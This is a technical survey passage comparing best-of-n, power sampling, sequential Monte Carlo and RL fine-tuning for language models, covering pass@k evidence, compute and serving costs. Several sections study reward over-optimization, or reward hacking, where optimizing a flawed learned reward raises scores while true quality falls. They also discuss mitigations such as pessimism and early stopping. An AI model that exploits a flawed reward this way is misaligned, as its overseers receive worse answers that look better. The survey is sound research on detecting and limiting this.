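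The gap between power sampling and reinforcement learning is wider on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used Karan and Du's settings with newer models. On MATH500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning across three model pairs. On the 2024 AIME competition, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0% with standard sampling, 9.6% with power sampling and 23.1% after reinforcement learning. Power sampling also raised the share of AIME responses with no final answer from 12% to 22%. The study's standard sampling already used a fairly low temperature, leaving power sampling less to improve, but this does not explain the gap on AIME.

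### Does training go beyond what the base model can produce?

Researchers compare base and trained models using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Zhang and colleagues describe a continuing dispute over whether training gives models new abilities. Yue and others found in 2025 that base models catch up with their trained versions when k is large, and concluded that reinforcement learning mainly helps models find solutions faster that the base model already had. The 2025 paper on ProRL, a prolonged training method, argues instead that training can expand the range of problems a model can solve, and Yuan and others argue that models learn new skills by composing old ones.

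Zhang and colleagues' own data fit the first view. They drew 512 responses to each of 120 AIME problems from each base and trained model:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 66.8 |

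The exact target p* could not produce such a crossover. With a correct yes-or-no reward, reweighting only moves probability from failing responses to passing ones, so the success rate on every problem, and therefore pass@k for every k, is at least as high as the base model's. If a trained model really falls behind the base model at large k, it has become worse at some problems, so training either missed p* on those problems or had a different target. The differences at k = 256 are too small to establish that a trained model has fallen behind, since 1.5 points is about two problems.

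A hybrid decoder gives stronger evidence that the loss of coverage is avoidable. It samples from the base model, but uses the trained model's token at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' most likely next tokens differ. With Qwen3-4B, its pass@1 was 19.0%, nearly as high as the trained model's. Its pass@256 was 67.5%, higher than the trained model's (95% interval for the difference, 0.8 to 11.0 points), though its lead over the base model could be chance. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain in pass@1, so the base model could already produce some of the better answers from a better starting point.

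The evidence on whether power sampling keeps more variety than training is mixed. Karan and Du found that power sampling's pass@k on MATH500 stayed above GRPO's for every k above 1 and matched the base model's at large k. In Zhang and colleagues' test with eight samples per problem, power sampling solved 400 problems and standard sampling solved 408. When Talwar and colleagues trained a model towards the power distribution, pass@k at large k rose slightly at α = 1.5 but fell as α increased further. Some of the variety that Karan and Du observed at α = 4 may therefore come from a sampling chain that had not reached the power distribution.

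Pass@k cannot settle the dispute by itself. A response with a base probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in 256 attempts, so its absence does not show that training created it. Correct answers can also come from luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would solve 23% of the problems within 256 attempts.

Pass@k also depends only on the total probability of correct responses, not on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose two models are each right 40% of the time, but one always makes the same error while the other splits its errors evenly among six answers. They have the same pass@k, but a majority vote over many samples fails with the first model and succeeds with the second. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found a related effect when they weighted votes among eight base-model responses to match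 the power distribution at α = 4. Accuracy fell in seven of nine tests, by as much as 18.5 points, even though the weights raised the average probability of a correct response in the setting they examined most closely. Part of the drop could be due to weight degeneracy, since one response may hold nearly all the weight when such steep weights are applied to eight long responses.

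## What happens when the reward is wrong?

The comparisons so far measure how closely each method follows the target p*. If the learned reward is wrong, p* is wrong too, and even a perfect sampler reproduces the error. When the learned reward overrates a response by e points, the target gives that response exp(e/β) times the weight it would have under the correct reward. An error of 4 points means a factor of about 55 at β = 1 and about 3,000 at β = 0.5. Extra computation can then make answers worse while their scores keep rising, an effect known as reward over-optimization or reward hacking.

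### One overrated response

Suppose D, the rare response in the toy case, has a learned reward of 4 but a true reward of 0, no better than A. The other three learned rewards are correct. Best-of-n returns D whenever D appears among the n draws. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is D's base probability of 0.01.

| Method | Probability of D | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
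|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.010 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.039 | 1.29 | 1.14 |
| Best-of-17 | 0.157 | 2.15 | 1.52 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.634 | 3.27 | 0.73 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1.000 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.208 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| Target, β = 0.5 | 0.794 | 3.50 | 0.32 |

Best-of-n improves at first because it finds C more often. Its true reward peaks at n = 17, and from n = 142 onwards it does worse than a single draw from the base model.

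D's probability under the target depends on β and not on the number of draws, so an exact sampler and a perfectly fine-tuned model wrongly return D equally often. A less accurate sampler returns D less often. At β = 1, for example, soft best-of-n with ten draws returns it only 7% of the time.

Training without a KL penalty can make D the usual answer. In an idealized version, each training step multiplies every response's probability by exp(0.1 × reward) and then normalizes. Ten steps give exactly the target at β = 1. D's probability reaches 79% after 20 steps and 97% after 30, so stopping this process early has the same effect as a KL penalty. A real training run can reinforce D only after sampling it.

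In this example, best-of-n with a well-chosen n does much better than the target, whose true reward is at most 0.82 for any β. Best-of-n depends only on D's rank, not on the size of the error. If D's learned reward were 2.1, just above C's, best-of-n would return the same responses, but the target at β = 0.3 would reach a true reward of 1.65. Using only ranks is safer when a few errors are very large, but the size of the reward is useful when errors are small.

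### The curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and measured how the true reward changed.

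They described the results in terms of d, the square root of KL(policy || base):

- for best-of-n, true reward gain = d (a − b d);
- for reinforcement learning, true reward gain = d (a − b log d).

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to the base model's level at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls back to the base model's level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak, so it declines more slowly.

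Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats of KL divergence), and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats). Larger reward models gave higher peaks. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

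KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing how hard two different methods have optimized, because a policy can move away from the base model in ways unrelated to reward. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, but this does not make it more prone to over-optimization. When they plotted true reward against learned reward instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true reward.

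Later work gives stronger support for the rise and fall in true reward than for the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) studied direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted them about equally well.

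Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derive one for a simplified model in which true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2sM) } ),

where s is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so on average at most 2sM of them are relevant, and the data contain no information about the rest. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2sM), moving further from the base model cannot raise this limit. Ten times as much data raises the useful divergence by at most about 2.3 nats. A real reward model generalizes from one response to similar ones, which the simplified model represents only through s.

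### Which errors cause a decline?

Optimizing an imperfect reward does not always lower the true reward. If the learned reward equals a normally distributed true reward plus independent normal noise, selecting for a high score always raises the true reward, though by less than the score. When the two variances are equal, the true reward rises half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline they observed mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

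*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to true rewards with an upper limit and independent errors of various shapes. A very high score can come from a very good response or from a very large error. With normal errors, large errors are so rare that the true reward keeps rising towards its maximum as n grows. With Laplace errors, which have thicker tails, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, such as Student t errors, extreme scores eventually carry no information about quality, and the true reward returns to the average of a random draw. Even normal errors can make best-of-n worse than random selection if they are largest for bad responses.

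A flaw in the top fraction δ of scores can change best-of-n's average true reward by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of possible rewards, where 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ is the probability that at least one of the n responses falls in that fraction. A test with 32 responses per prompt can therefore easily miss a flaw in the top 0.1% of scores, even though the same flaw may determine most of the results at n = 10,000.

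*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states that as n grows, the true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction or has a single turning point, whatever the true reward is. That claim is too general, as a counterexample shows. Suppose the top 0.01% of scores belong to good responses, the rest of the top 1% to bad ones, the next 50% to good ones and all lower scores to bad ones. The chance of a good response is then 50% at n = 1, 92% at n = 8, 10% at n = 1,000 and almost 100% at n = 100,000. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove the correct general result, that the true reward under best-of-n has no more turning points than the curve of average true reward against score rank. Stopping at the first decline in true reward is therefore safe only if that curve has a single peak.

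In tests with real reward models, such failures were uncommon. Gui, Shao and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all on programming problems, the top-scoring eighth of responses were worse than average. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and fell by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, any selection reduced accuracy, by 7.6 to 17.1 points at n = 32.

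Gui, Shao and colleagues then used half the data to choose a limit on n and the other half to test it. On the six problem combinations, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with best-of-32. A rank-based form of soft best-of-n raised it by the same amount. Ordinary ranking accuracy and their measure of the top scores were about equally good at predicting where a limit would help.

The shape of the errors also determines whether a KL penalty gives any protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true reward. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies obtain arbitrarily high learned reward while being no better than the base model. Suppose a worthless response has a base probability of one in a trillion and a learned reward of one million. Raising its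 probability to one in a thousand adds 1,000 to the average learned reward but increases the KL divergence by only about 0.02 nats. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

### Coverage and pessimism

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how well any sampling method can do with a flawed reward. The methods they consider can draw responses from the base model and look up each response's probability and learned reward. They measure the flaw by ε², the average squared difference between learned and true reward over the base model's responses. A method's regret is how far its average true reward falls short of that of some better policy.

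The difficulty is that the better policy may favour responses that are rare under the base model, where even large errors add little to ε². Huang and colleagues measure this with a coefficient for average-case coverage,

C_avg = E[ π(y) / p0(y) ],

where π is the better policy and the average is over its responses. This is the χ² + 1 that determines the effective sample size in importance sampling, with π as the target. A high value means poor coverage.

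For any method, they prove that there are cases in which the regret is at least

¼ √( C_avg ε² ).

With C_avg = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.025. More draws cannot remove it, because they do not show where the learned reward is wrong.

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues bound the regret, up to a constant factor, by

R C_avg log(R/ε) / n + √( n ε² ),

where rewards lie between 0 and R and n is large enough for the bound to apply. The first term is the cost of not finding good responses, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the cost of believing the learned reward. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, so it can multiply the average squared error by at most n.

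The bound is smallest when n is roughly (R C_avg log(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3). Beyond that value, the second term grows faster than the first shrinks. At the best n, the regret is proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, while the lower bound for all methods is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, before constants. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case no choice of n improves on ε^(2/3).

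The exception is when no response is much more likely under the better policy than under the base model. Best-of-n then comes within a logarithmic factor of √(C_max ε²), where C_max is the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for a response. If rewards are yes-or-no and the better policy is the base model filtered to correct answers, this ratio is the same for every answer the filtered model can give, so C_max equals C_avg and a well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal.

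Huang and colleagues' remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a different target:

π_χ(y) = p0(y) max( 0, (r(y) − λ)/β ),

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. This distribution maximizes the average learned reward minus a penalty of β/2 times the χ² divergence from the base model. It raises a response's probability in proportion to its reward, whereas p* raises it exponentially. At β = 1 in the toy case, it returns D 4.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% for p*. Its highest true reward at any β is 1.50, close to the 1.52 of best-of-17 and well above the 0.82 of p*, although finding the best setting for each method requires knowing the true rewards.

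The algorithm draws N responses from the base model and uses them to estimate λ. It then applies rejection sampling, accepting a response y with probability (r(y) − λ)/(R − λ), or zero if that is negative. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw from the base model. It needs roughly R/β draws, ignoring logarithmic factors. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about ten, whereas rejection sampling from p* can need up to exp(10), or about 22,000.

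With the right β, the regret is within a constant factor of √(C_avg ε²), which matches the lower bound. Choosing that β requires knowing ε and C_avg, which users normally don't know. But for any fixed β, the guarantee still holds as N grows, so the user doesn't have to keep computation below a critical amount. Performance can still fall toward the guaranteed level if it starts above it.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini as the base model. The table gives the percentage lift in accuracy over the base model:

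| Reward model | Parameters | InferenceTimePessimism | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | 0.9 ± 0.9 | −5.6 ± 1.1 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 4.1 ± 1.1 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 12.1 ± 1.0 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | 12.4 ± 0.9 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |

InferenceTimePessimism clearly differs from best-of-n only with the weakest reward model, where it mainly avoids harm. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers chose its best β but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. On two other benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, the error ranges of the two methods overlap for every reward model. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because all these tasks have yes-or-no rewards, for which their theory predicts little difference.

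### The reply based on win rate

Block also co-wrote the main reply, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block argue that average true reward is often the wrong measure, because people usually supply only comparisons between responses. They instead judge methods by win rate against the base model. They also replace ε² with the pairwise error, which is essentially how often the learned and true rewards disagree about which of two base-model responses is better.

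The pairwise error in the toy case is 0.014. Raising D's learned reward from 4 to 400 would multiply ε² by 10,000 but would not change the pairwise error or best-of-n's selections. The pairwise error is therefore the more natural measure for a method that uses only ranks.

Sriraman and Block prove that the win-rate regret of best-of-n is at most, apart from logarithms and constants,

n × (pairwise error) + E_n,

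where E_n is the sum, over all responses, of the better policy's probability in excess of n times the base model's. The first term grows with n and the second shrinks. They also prove that for any method there are cases in which it cannot do better than the best balance between these terms, up to a logarithmic factor. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is therefore essentially optimal for win rate.

The true reward still declines when n is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N responses and returning a random one from the top N/M by score. This makes no response more than about M times as likely as before, however large N is. In the toy case, M = 10 means choosing from the top 10% of base responses, which are C and D. As N grows, the method returns C 90% of the time and D 10%, for a true reward of 1.80. But with M = 100 it returns D every time, so the user has to tune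 M instead of n.

They also show that InferenceTimePessimism's target can be a poor choice for win rate. Even with the best β, its regret can be arbitrarily many times that of the top-fraction method.

The two papers use different measures of success and different assumptions about the learned reward, so their results do not contradict each other. Huang and colleagues' worst cases depend on rare responses that change the average a lot but barely affect a win rate. For yes-or-no rewards the measures agree, and both papers find best-of-n nearly optimal.

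The appropriate measure depends on how much harm a bad answer can do. If D's true reward were −100, perhaps because it gave dangerous medical advice, best-of-17 would have an average true reward of about −14, compared with −0.5 for the base model. Best-of-17's win rate would be the same as if D were only slightly worse than A. Win rate is suitable for comparing acceptable chat answers, but it is a weak test of safety when rare answers can do serious harm.

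### Softer selection and a tempered base model

Soft best-of-n limits the damage from too many draws because it approaches p*. With 1,000 draws in the toy case, its true reward is about 0.8 at β = 1, while that of ordinary best-of-n is almost zero. Aminian and colleagues bound the gap in average true reward between soft best-of-n and the optimal policy. In both their theory and experiments, smoothing reduces over-optimization, especially when the learned reward is poor.

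The temperature still has to suit the reward model. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which uses responses with known true rewards to choose n for best-of-n or the temperature for soft best-of-n. If the learned reward is useless, the best setting may be one that ignores it.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* combines the reward with the exponent α from power sampling. The target becomes proportional to p0(y)^α exp(w r(y)), where w replaces 1/β and may be negative. With α above 1, a rare response needs a higher reward to be selected. With α = 2 and w = 1 in the toy case, D's probability falls from 20.8% to 0.8%, but C's also falls, from 25% to 9%, because tempering penalizes all rare responses, good or bad. Increasing w to 2 restores some of the reward's influence and gives a true reward of 0.88, only slightly better than the 0.82 available without tempering.

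The first experiment used multiple-choice science questions and an artificial reward whose accuracy the researchers could control. They fitted α and w on 200 questions with known answers and tested them on 4,041 others. With an accurate reward, the fitted α was close to zero, so the base model had little influence on the method's answers. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time (roughly chance level), w became negative. A reward that is reliably wrong still helps to rule out answers, but only if someone has checked it against known answers.

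The full method, a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP), combines several models and fits a weight for each. On GSM8K, the pool consisted of four small language models, and their average log-probabilities per token served as scores. One model generated up to 200 answers per problem:

| Model generating answers | Single sample | Strongest best-of-n | SLOP, sampled | SLOP, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
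| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Best-of-n achieves nearly as much as SLOP, so most of the improvement over a single sample comes from selecting among many answers. SLOP scores up to 3.4 points higher, but this advantage disappears when the strongest model generates the answers. These scores are averages over different numbers of draws, and SLOP was also more stable as that number grew.

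Pooling helps most when the models make different mistakes. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* shows this for a simplified case with m equally reliable models whose scores have correlation η. Pooling them multiplies the squared signal-to-noise ratio of a single model by m/(1 + η(m − 1)). With a correlation of 0.5, four models give a factor of 1.6, and adding more models cannot raise it above 2.

### Which protections work in training?

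Best-of-n limits how much more likely any response can become, but training has no such limit. Best-of-17 can return a one-in-a-million mistake at most 17 times in a million, while training can make that mistake common by finding and reinforcing it. A KL penalty limits only the average log ratio between the policy and the base model, so the ratio for a single response can still be large, as the example with the worthless response shows. Training can also spread an exploit to behaviour that the reward never scored, which selection from a fixed model cannot do.

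Early stopping carries over to fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues found that changing the strength of the KL penalty in their reinforcement learning runs did not change the true reward at a given distance from the base model, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The χ² penalty can also be used in training. Huang and colleagues adapted it from a training method, and earlier work had proved a guarantee of the same form for that method. But a trained network may only approximate the regularized distribution, as with p*.

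Rafailov and colleagues found that models trained directly on preferences also get worse as they move further from the base model, often before completing one pass through the training data. DPO, one such method, has no explicit reward model to exploit, but its loss does not directly constrain responses missing from the preference data.

Developers can tune either method against true labels, but sampling is easier to tune because changing n or the temperature does not require another training run. With fine-tuning, they have to compare saved versions of the model or train again with a different penalty.

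Collecting new comparisons during training addresses the faulty reward itself. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b d log k to the final true reward, where b and d are the constants from their reinforcement learning formula. This is a projection, not an experimental result, and it assumes that the constants stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up. A sampler can also benefit from new comparisons if they include the high-scoring responses that selection favours, since responses like D rarely appear in an ordinary sample.

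## What does each approach cost?

Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute once and little for each response, while sampling needs less training but more compute per response. Generating sixteen responses one after another uses the same number of tokens as generating them in parallel, but the user waits far longer. A single total would hide this difference, so the table lists five requirements separately. T is the number of tokens in a response, M is the average number of draws in rejection sampling, and training uses R responses that each take as much compute as k generations.

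| Cost | One fine-tuned sample | Best-of-n | Rejection sampling | SMC with N particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | T | nT, in parallel | MT on average, no limit | NT, in parallel |
| Reward-model calls | None | n, in parallel | M on average, no limit | N per scoring point, in parallel |
| Memory | One response | Up to n responses | One response, if draws run in sequence | Up to N responses, fewer if they share beginnings |
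| Delay | One response | Longest of n | M responses on average, no limit | Longest of N, plus a pause at each resampling |
| Training | kR generations, often plus a reward model | Reward model, if learned | Reward model, if learned | Reward model and twist, if learned |

Response length varies from prompt to prompt under every method, but developers can cap it. In rejection sampling, the number of draws also varies, and it has no cap. Lipkin and colleagues therefore call it a Las Vegas algorithm, meaning an exact method with a random running time. In the toy case at β = 1, where M is 20.8, about one request in twenty needs more than 60 draws. M can be much larger for other prompts.

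Running the draws in groups reduces the delay. With groups of 16, the toy sampler needs 1.8 rounds on average, although it makes 29 draws instead of 21. It has to return the accepted response that comes first in a fixed order, because returning whichever one finished first would make short responses too common.

SMC calls the reward model more often than best-of-n does. With 32 particles and a score every 64 tokens, a 512-token response takes 256 calls, compared with 32 for best-of-32. The difference in computation is smaller if the reward model can reuse its computation on earlier tokens. The number of particles needed can also rise with response length. Golowich and colleagues note that total computation then grows faster than length, although parallel running time does not.

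### When does training pay for itself?

After A answers, the fine-tuned model has cost kR + A generations and best-of-n has cost nA. The two are equal when

A = kR / (n − 1).

With R = 1,000,000, k = 4 and n = 16, training uses less total compute than sampling after about 267,000 answers. The break-even point is 1.3 million answers at n = 4 and about 63,000 at n = 64. A k of 4 is plausible because a training update takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as generating the response.

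Faria and Smith estimate that DPO training of their 8-billion-parameter comparison model took 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the training used as much compute as generating 2.2 million responses of 500 tokens. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses per answer, so its extra compute would exceed the training compute after about 146,000 answers.

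The formula's weakest point is its assumption that the two methods give equally good answers. Raman, Asi and Kale (2025) note in *AdaBoN* that best-of-n may need an n as large as 10,000 to compete with trained models. At that n, training would break even after 400 answers. The n needed to match a trained model also depends on the task. In the *Power-SMC* experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, best-of-64 selected by the base model's own likelihood scored 71.4% on MATH500, below the GRPO-trained model's 78.0%. On the programming problems in HumanEval, best-of-64 scored higher, at 59.7% to the trained model's 53.7%.

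Counting reward-model calls lowers the break-even point to about 161,000 answers if scoring a response takes as much compute as generating it. Training then takes the equivalent of 5 million generations, and best-of-16 takes the equivalent of 32 per answer. If both methods use a reward model, the compute needed to train it doesn't affect the comparison. DPO doesn't need a reward model, which favours fine-tuning further.

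Frequent changes to the target count against fine-tuning, because the developer has to spend most of kR again each time. The comparison therefore depends on how many answers the model gives before the next change.

### Memory and time on a real server

A language model's key-value cache stores intermediate results for every token processed so far, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. Candidates generated in parallel can share the cache for the prompt, but each needs its own for the tokens it doesn't share with the others.

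The extra computation can take little time. To generate one token, a GPU has to load all the model's weights from memory, which leaves most of its arithmetic capacity idle. It can use that capacity to extend several candidates with the same load. In *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues (2026) calculate that extra candidates, or particles, add almost no time until the GPU reaches its arithmetic limit, after which speed falls in proportion to their number.

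In the paper's example, the limit is 295 tokens per pass. A small model drafts 16 tokens for each particle, and the large model scores them and adds one more, so a request with 8 particles uses 136 tokens per pass. Only two such requests fit under the limit. On a busy server, extra particles therefore take capacity from other users.

Resampling makes SMC harder to serve than best-of-n, because each copied particle also needs the original's cache. Emara and colleagues copy pointers to the cache instead of the data itself, which works because a copy and its original have identical beginnings. With 8 particles, this reduced cache use by 72.3%. *Power-SMC* uses a similar method. After resampling, its 64 particles typically descend from about 14 distinct ones, so it stores one cache for each of those until the copies diverge. This lowers peak storage during resampling from 128 caches to 78.

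The particles also have to wait for one another, because each one's chance of survival depends on the whole pool's weights. A finished particle stays in the pool with its weight frozen while the others continue. Best-of-n has to wait only at the end, until the longest response in the batch is finished. Uneven lengths reduce throughput. In server logs from *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025), it fell from 650 tokens per second with 14 requests running to 271 tokens per second 50 seconds later, when only 5 were left.

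If cache memory runs out, the server evicts a request, returns it to the queue and later recomputes its cache. *ServeCast* (2026) includes this process in its model of serving speed. In SMC, one evicted particle could delay all the others.

The delays measured for *Power-SMC* are nevertheless encouraging. With 64 particles, it took between 0.76 and 3.14 times as long as ordinary decoding across 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Its peak memory on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B was 18.38 GB, compared with 15.45 GB for a single response. The Metropolis–Hastings sampler took 10 to 43 times as long as ordinary decoding because each update has to wait for the previous one. These tests used general research software rather than a serving system with many users, and they used the model's own probabilities as weights, so they leave out the time and memory a separate reward model would need.

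Emara and colleagues built their sampler on SGLang, a serving system. On four H100 GPUs, it generated 342 tokens per second from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 5.2 times the speed of ordinary decoding. Most of that gain comes from the small drafting model. The sampler targeted the large model's own distribution, and adding a reward is only a proposal. The result shows that resampling can run fast on current hardware, but not how much compute reward-guided sequential Monte Carlo would need.

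### Stopping early

Best-of-n draws as many responses for an easy prompt as for a hard one. An adaptive rule can instead draw responses one at a time and stop when one is good enough.

For continuous rewards, the possible saving in draws can be calculated from each response's rank, which is the fraction of base-model draws that score below it. A rule that stops at the first rank above 1 − 1/a needs a draws on average and returns an average rank of 1 − 1/(2a). Best-of-n returns an average rank of 1 − 1/(n+1). The two are equal when a = (n+1)/2, so the sequential rule matches best-of-40's average rank with 20.5 draws on average, 48.75% fewer.

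However, the sequential rule has a different output distribution from best-of-40. It returns a random response from the top 4.9%, which has a KL divergence from the base model of 3.02 nats, compared with 2.71 for best-of-40. It also replaces one round of parallel generation with an average of 20.5 consecutive rounds, and the number of rounds has no upper limit.

A practical stopping rule has to estimate the ranks from the responses drawn so far. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, draw one response at a time and stop when the expected improvement from another no longer justifies generating it. They matched the reward of best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer generations on average.

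*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) limits delay by allowing at most two batches. Its rule measures how long the first batch took and is less likely to request a second when the server is slow. In simulations at the reward level of best-of-40, the rule saved 10.1% of generations, and would have saved 25.0% if given the true ranks. The saving almost disappears when delay is weighted heavily and doesn't depend on batch size. With each second of delay counted as ten generations, it was 0.5% of the combined total of generations and delay. If delay grows in proportion to batch size and each second counts as 100 generations, the saving is 28.2%, because a smaller first batch also finishes sooner.

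Another approach moves samples from easy prompts to hard ones. Raman and colleagues give an example with two prompts that the base model solves 95% and 5% of the time. Drawing 25 responses for each solves 1.72 prompts on average. Drawing ten for each and giving the other 30 to a prompt that is still unsolved raises this to 1.87. In their experiments, a two-stage method of this kind remained competitive with uniform sampling that had a 20% larger budget. The two-stage method needs a group of prompts. Jacobson and colleagues point out that for one user's prompt, it would use the full budget and take two rounds.

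Savings also depend on the model. On GSM8K, the method in *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) used 29.7% fewer samples than a fixed n of 16 with Phi-3-medium, but only 14.4% fewer with the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. If quality stayed the same, the larger saving would mean that training breaks even after about 390,000 answers instead of 267,000.

Jacobson and colleagues describe two methods that stop poor candidates before they are complete. Speculative Rejection drops responses whose partial scores are low, and ST-BoN keeps the one whose early internal states agree most with the others'. Dropping half the candidates a quarter of the way through would reduce the number of tokens generated in best-of-16 to that of ten full responses. As in SMC, a good response with a poor beginning may be lost.

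Adaptive sampling also creates a billing problem. A provider that charges by the token could keep sampling after its stopping rule is met. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) demonstrates such a strategy for adaptive best-of-n and leaves reliable auditing to future work.

### Which is cheaper in practice?

At 10,000 answers a day, training in the example above takes 27 days to break even. A developer who changes the reward every two weeks would never reach that point and is better off sampling. Best-of-n can use a new reward immediately, but SMC with a learned twist may need the twist retrained.

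Sampling also suits rare, high-stakes questions. Generating 1,000 candidates for each of 1,000 questions a year takes a million generations, a quarter of what training takes. This is worthwhile only if the reward is reliable enough to select from that many candidates.

For mass use, training is cheaper. At a million answers a day, it pays for itself in under seven hours.

Under a strict delay limit, one fine-tuned sample is the safest choice. Best-of-n can be nearly as fast if the server has spare capacity, but sequential methods cannot. According to *Power-SMC*, a Metropolis–Hastings chain with ten updates per block takes at least six times the computation of ordinary decoding, even if each update rewrites only the latest block.

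### Parallel sampling in deployed systems

Companies already sell parallel computation as a premium service. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it described the pro version as its ordinary reasoning model set to use parallel computation at inference time. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 had three Pro variants. The strongest, Sol Pro, passed 31.5% of the time on one benchmark of multi-step analysis, compared with 28.7% for standard Sol.

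OpenAI offers Astra Pro to Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, but its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no details of how Astra Pro generates or selects answers. It is therefore unclear whether the current product uses anything like best-of-n.

Developers can build best-of-n themselves, but they pay for every candidate. Astra's standard price is $50 per million output tokens, so a 2,000-token response costs 10 cents and sixteen of them cost $1.60, before input tokens and scoring. Developers pay this even if the extra candidates cost the provider almost nothing to generate. OpenAI also offers up to twice the speed at twice the standard price.

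Parallel sampling can appear to need no safety testing of its own. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations for GPT-5's parallel setting, because it judged the ordinary model's results to be strong proxies. If that setting picks the highest-scoring of several responses, as best-of-n does, this is reasonable for common behaviour but less so for rare failures, because with 16 candidates, a response that the scorer overrates can become up to 16 times as likely.

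## How can sampling and fine-tuning be combined?

Sampling and fine-tuning can be combined in three ways. A sampler can produce training data, so that the model learns to give in one draw what the sampler selected from many. A sampler can also draw from the fine-tuned model instead of the base model, and correct the fine-tuned model's errors. Finally, training can account for the sampler that will be used with the finished model.

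### Training on selected samples

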